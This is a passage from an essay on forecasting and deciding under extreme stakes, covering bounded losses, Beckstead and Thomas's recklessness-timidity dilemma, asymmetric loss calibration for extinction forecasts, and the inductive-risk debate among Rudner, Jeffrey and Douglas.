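A ceiling on losses also creates an ethical problem. Suppose a government measures a disaster by the number of deaths and applies the bounded formula with a ceiling of 100 million. A disaster that kills 1 billion people then has a loss of 91 million, and one that kills all 8 billion has a loss of 99 million. The government would prefer a 9% chance of killing everyone to a 10% chance of killing 1 billion, because the expected loss is 8.9 million for the first and 9.1 million for the second. Raising the ceiling would fix this example, but the same problem would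 arise with larger numbers.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has problems of this kind. Their paper begins with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years with less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and dies that night.

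Any theory of how to value such gambles must therefore accept at least one of these:

- *Recklessness*: for any certain benefit, however good, an arbitrarily small chance of some larger benefit is better.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no increase in a benefit, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Intransitivity*: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

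The same choice arises for bad outcomes. Under a theory that sets no limit on losses, a certain disaster is preferable to a minute chance of a sufficiently worse one. Under a theory that sets a limit, a far worse disaster can be preferable if it is slightly less likely, as in the government's choice above. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially strongly against timidity about bad outcomes.

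One of those arguments starts with a device that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose an engineer redesigns it to save 10,000 lives, but the new design has a 1% failure rate and saves only 999 when it fails. This is clearly an improvement. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the device saves a vast number of people with probability 9.9% and nobody when it fails. A timid theory may imply that this device is no better than the original, although every redesign made it better.

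A limit can also make a decision depend on things the decision can't affect. If the total value of the world is already close to the limit because of good lives in a distant galaxy, helping people on Earth counts for very little. Similarly, a government that put a ceiling on the total losses it counts would care less about preventing new deaths after a terrible war.

Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas construct a version of the St. Petersburg game that a reckless theory must rank above every prize the player could win, so the player would want to trade any prize for another chance to play. They also argue that, with minimal further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any certain finite one. Applied to bad outcomes, this gives the forecaster who reports 1 for anything possible with an infinite loss. Someone who gives up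 transitivity avoids both conclusions but may have no best option.

### Stating a trade-off

A forecaster can also keep the loss unbounded but fix $a$ at a finite value, which requires someone to say how much worse underprediction is than overprediction. Cressie used disaster spending to calibrate $a$ for floods and set $a = 3.76/\sigma$, which puts the forecast at the 97% point of a normal distribution. Cressie notes that knowing more about the distribution would improve the calibration, and rejects minimizing the maximum loss because it ignores how likely the outcomes are.

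This calibration suits a river whose crest is roughly normally distributed, but it fails for a yes/no event. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a rarer event has a smaller $\sigma$ and a larger $a$. Credences of 0.1%, 1% and 50% lead to reports of 94%, 88% and 91%, so the forecaster would report a higher figure for a one-in-a-thousand risk than for an even chance.

Dixit and colleagues review other ways to choose $a$, including asking an expert. For house prices in the 21 counties of New Jersey, they tried a method that increases the asymmetry until a further increase adds little protection against the more serious error. It produced two candidate values of $a$, and the forecasts averaged about the 85th percentile with one and the 99th with the other. When they left out information such as household income, the method gave an asymmetry so large that the forecasts would have been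 far too high. The method also needs a set of past errors, which nobody has for human extinction.

For extinction, someone would have to state the trade-off directly. One way is to compare the loss from reporting 0 when extinction happens with the loss from reporting 1 when it doesn't:

$$\frac{e^a-a-1}{e^{-a}+a-1}.$$

Suppose we count only the 8 billion people now alive, at 10 million dollars each, and suppose a false alarm leads the world to give up one year's output. Extinction is then about 800 times as bad as the false alarm, which gives $a \approx 8.7$. If we instead count Bostrom's $10^{16}$ future lives, the ratio is about a billion and $a \approx 23.9$. The reports would be:

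| Credence | Ratio of 800 | Ratio of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 71% |
| 1% | 47% | 81% |
| 10% | 74% | 90% |

Both sets of reports are finite and well separated, and a reader who knows the ratio can recover the credence. So a forecast can stay informative under extreme stakes, provided they are finite and the forecaster discloses them. Without the ratio, a reader can't tell whether a report of about 70% means a credence of 10% or 0.1%.

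This method fails for anyone who thinks no finite benefit could compensate for extinction, because the ratio is then infinite. It also fails if the response to a false alarm could cause extinction, since both errors then carry the same extreme loss. Even people who accept a finite ratio disagree about whether to count future lives, so a forecaster who builds one ratio into the figure decides that ethical question for every reader.

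### Reporting the credence and applying the stakes later

Readers can apply their own stakes if the forecaster reports the credence alone. Suppose a hydrologist thinks a levee has a 2% chance of failing tonight, and these people want to know what to do:

| Reader | Acts if the chance exceeds | Decision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| A family deciding whether to move its car | 0.1% | Move it |
| Officials deciding whether to evacuate | 1% | Evacuate |
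| A factory deciding whether to shut down | 5% | Stay open |

If the hydrologist applied an outcome weight of 100, they would report 67% and the factory would shut down too. The unweighted 2% suits all three readers, whereas no single weight does. For a quantity such as a river's crest, the hydrologist can report the whole distribution, and each reader can look up the chance of the height that matters to them. Under a proper score, the hydrologist gets the best expected score by reporting either the probability or the distribution honestly, although the extreme tail can't be fully checked against any record of outcomes.

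Separating the report from the decision doesn't remove the problem of infinite losses, because someone who considers a levee failure infinitely bad will still evacuate at any positive probability. But that person's values no longer affect the report that the family and the factory read, and other people can see how small a probability led to the decision.

Officials might dismiss a 2% chance of failure as negligible. It would help to tell them as well that, by the town's own estimates, an evacuation is worthwhile when the chance is above 1%. This gives them the same reason to act as an exaggerated forecast would, without misleading them about the risk.

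### Can scientists keep the stakes out of their judgments?

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether this separation is possible. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits Rudner, among others, with recognizing that coherent planning under uncertainty requires attention to both knowledge and values.

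Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey also pointed out that a hypothesis can matter to many different decisions, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. The evidence that a batch of vaccine is safe might be good enough for animals but not for children. Likewise, no single standard of evidence about the levee would suit the family, the officials and the factory.

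Rudner had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey held that a credence of 2% is a state of mind and doesn't require accepting any further hypothesis. That answers the logical point, but a published figure also depends on many practical choices that a scientist has to make about data and methods.

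Heather Douglas focused on those choices in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examining slides of rat livers had to decide whether borderline changes counted as tumors. Counting them raises the chance that regulators will restrict a harmless dose, while leaving them out raises the chance that they will allow a harmful one. In a later passage quoted in *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of the cold fusion controversy, Douglas notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas argues that society should hold scientists to the same standard as everyone else, which includes considering the consequences of their errors.

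Douglas is right that scientists can't avoid such choices, but they can often show how much the choices matter. Suppose a town's records cover 100 years, with two clear levee failures and two doubtful ones. The estimated annual chance of failure is 2% if the hydrologist excludes the doubtful cases and 4% if the hydrologist includes them. Including them as a precaution therefore doubles the estimate, whereas an outcome weight of a million would turn 2% into 99.995%. The hydrologist can also publish both the 2% and 4% figures and explain the difference. Officials who evacuate above 1% would evacuate with either figure, and the factory would stay open in both cases.
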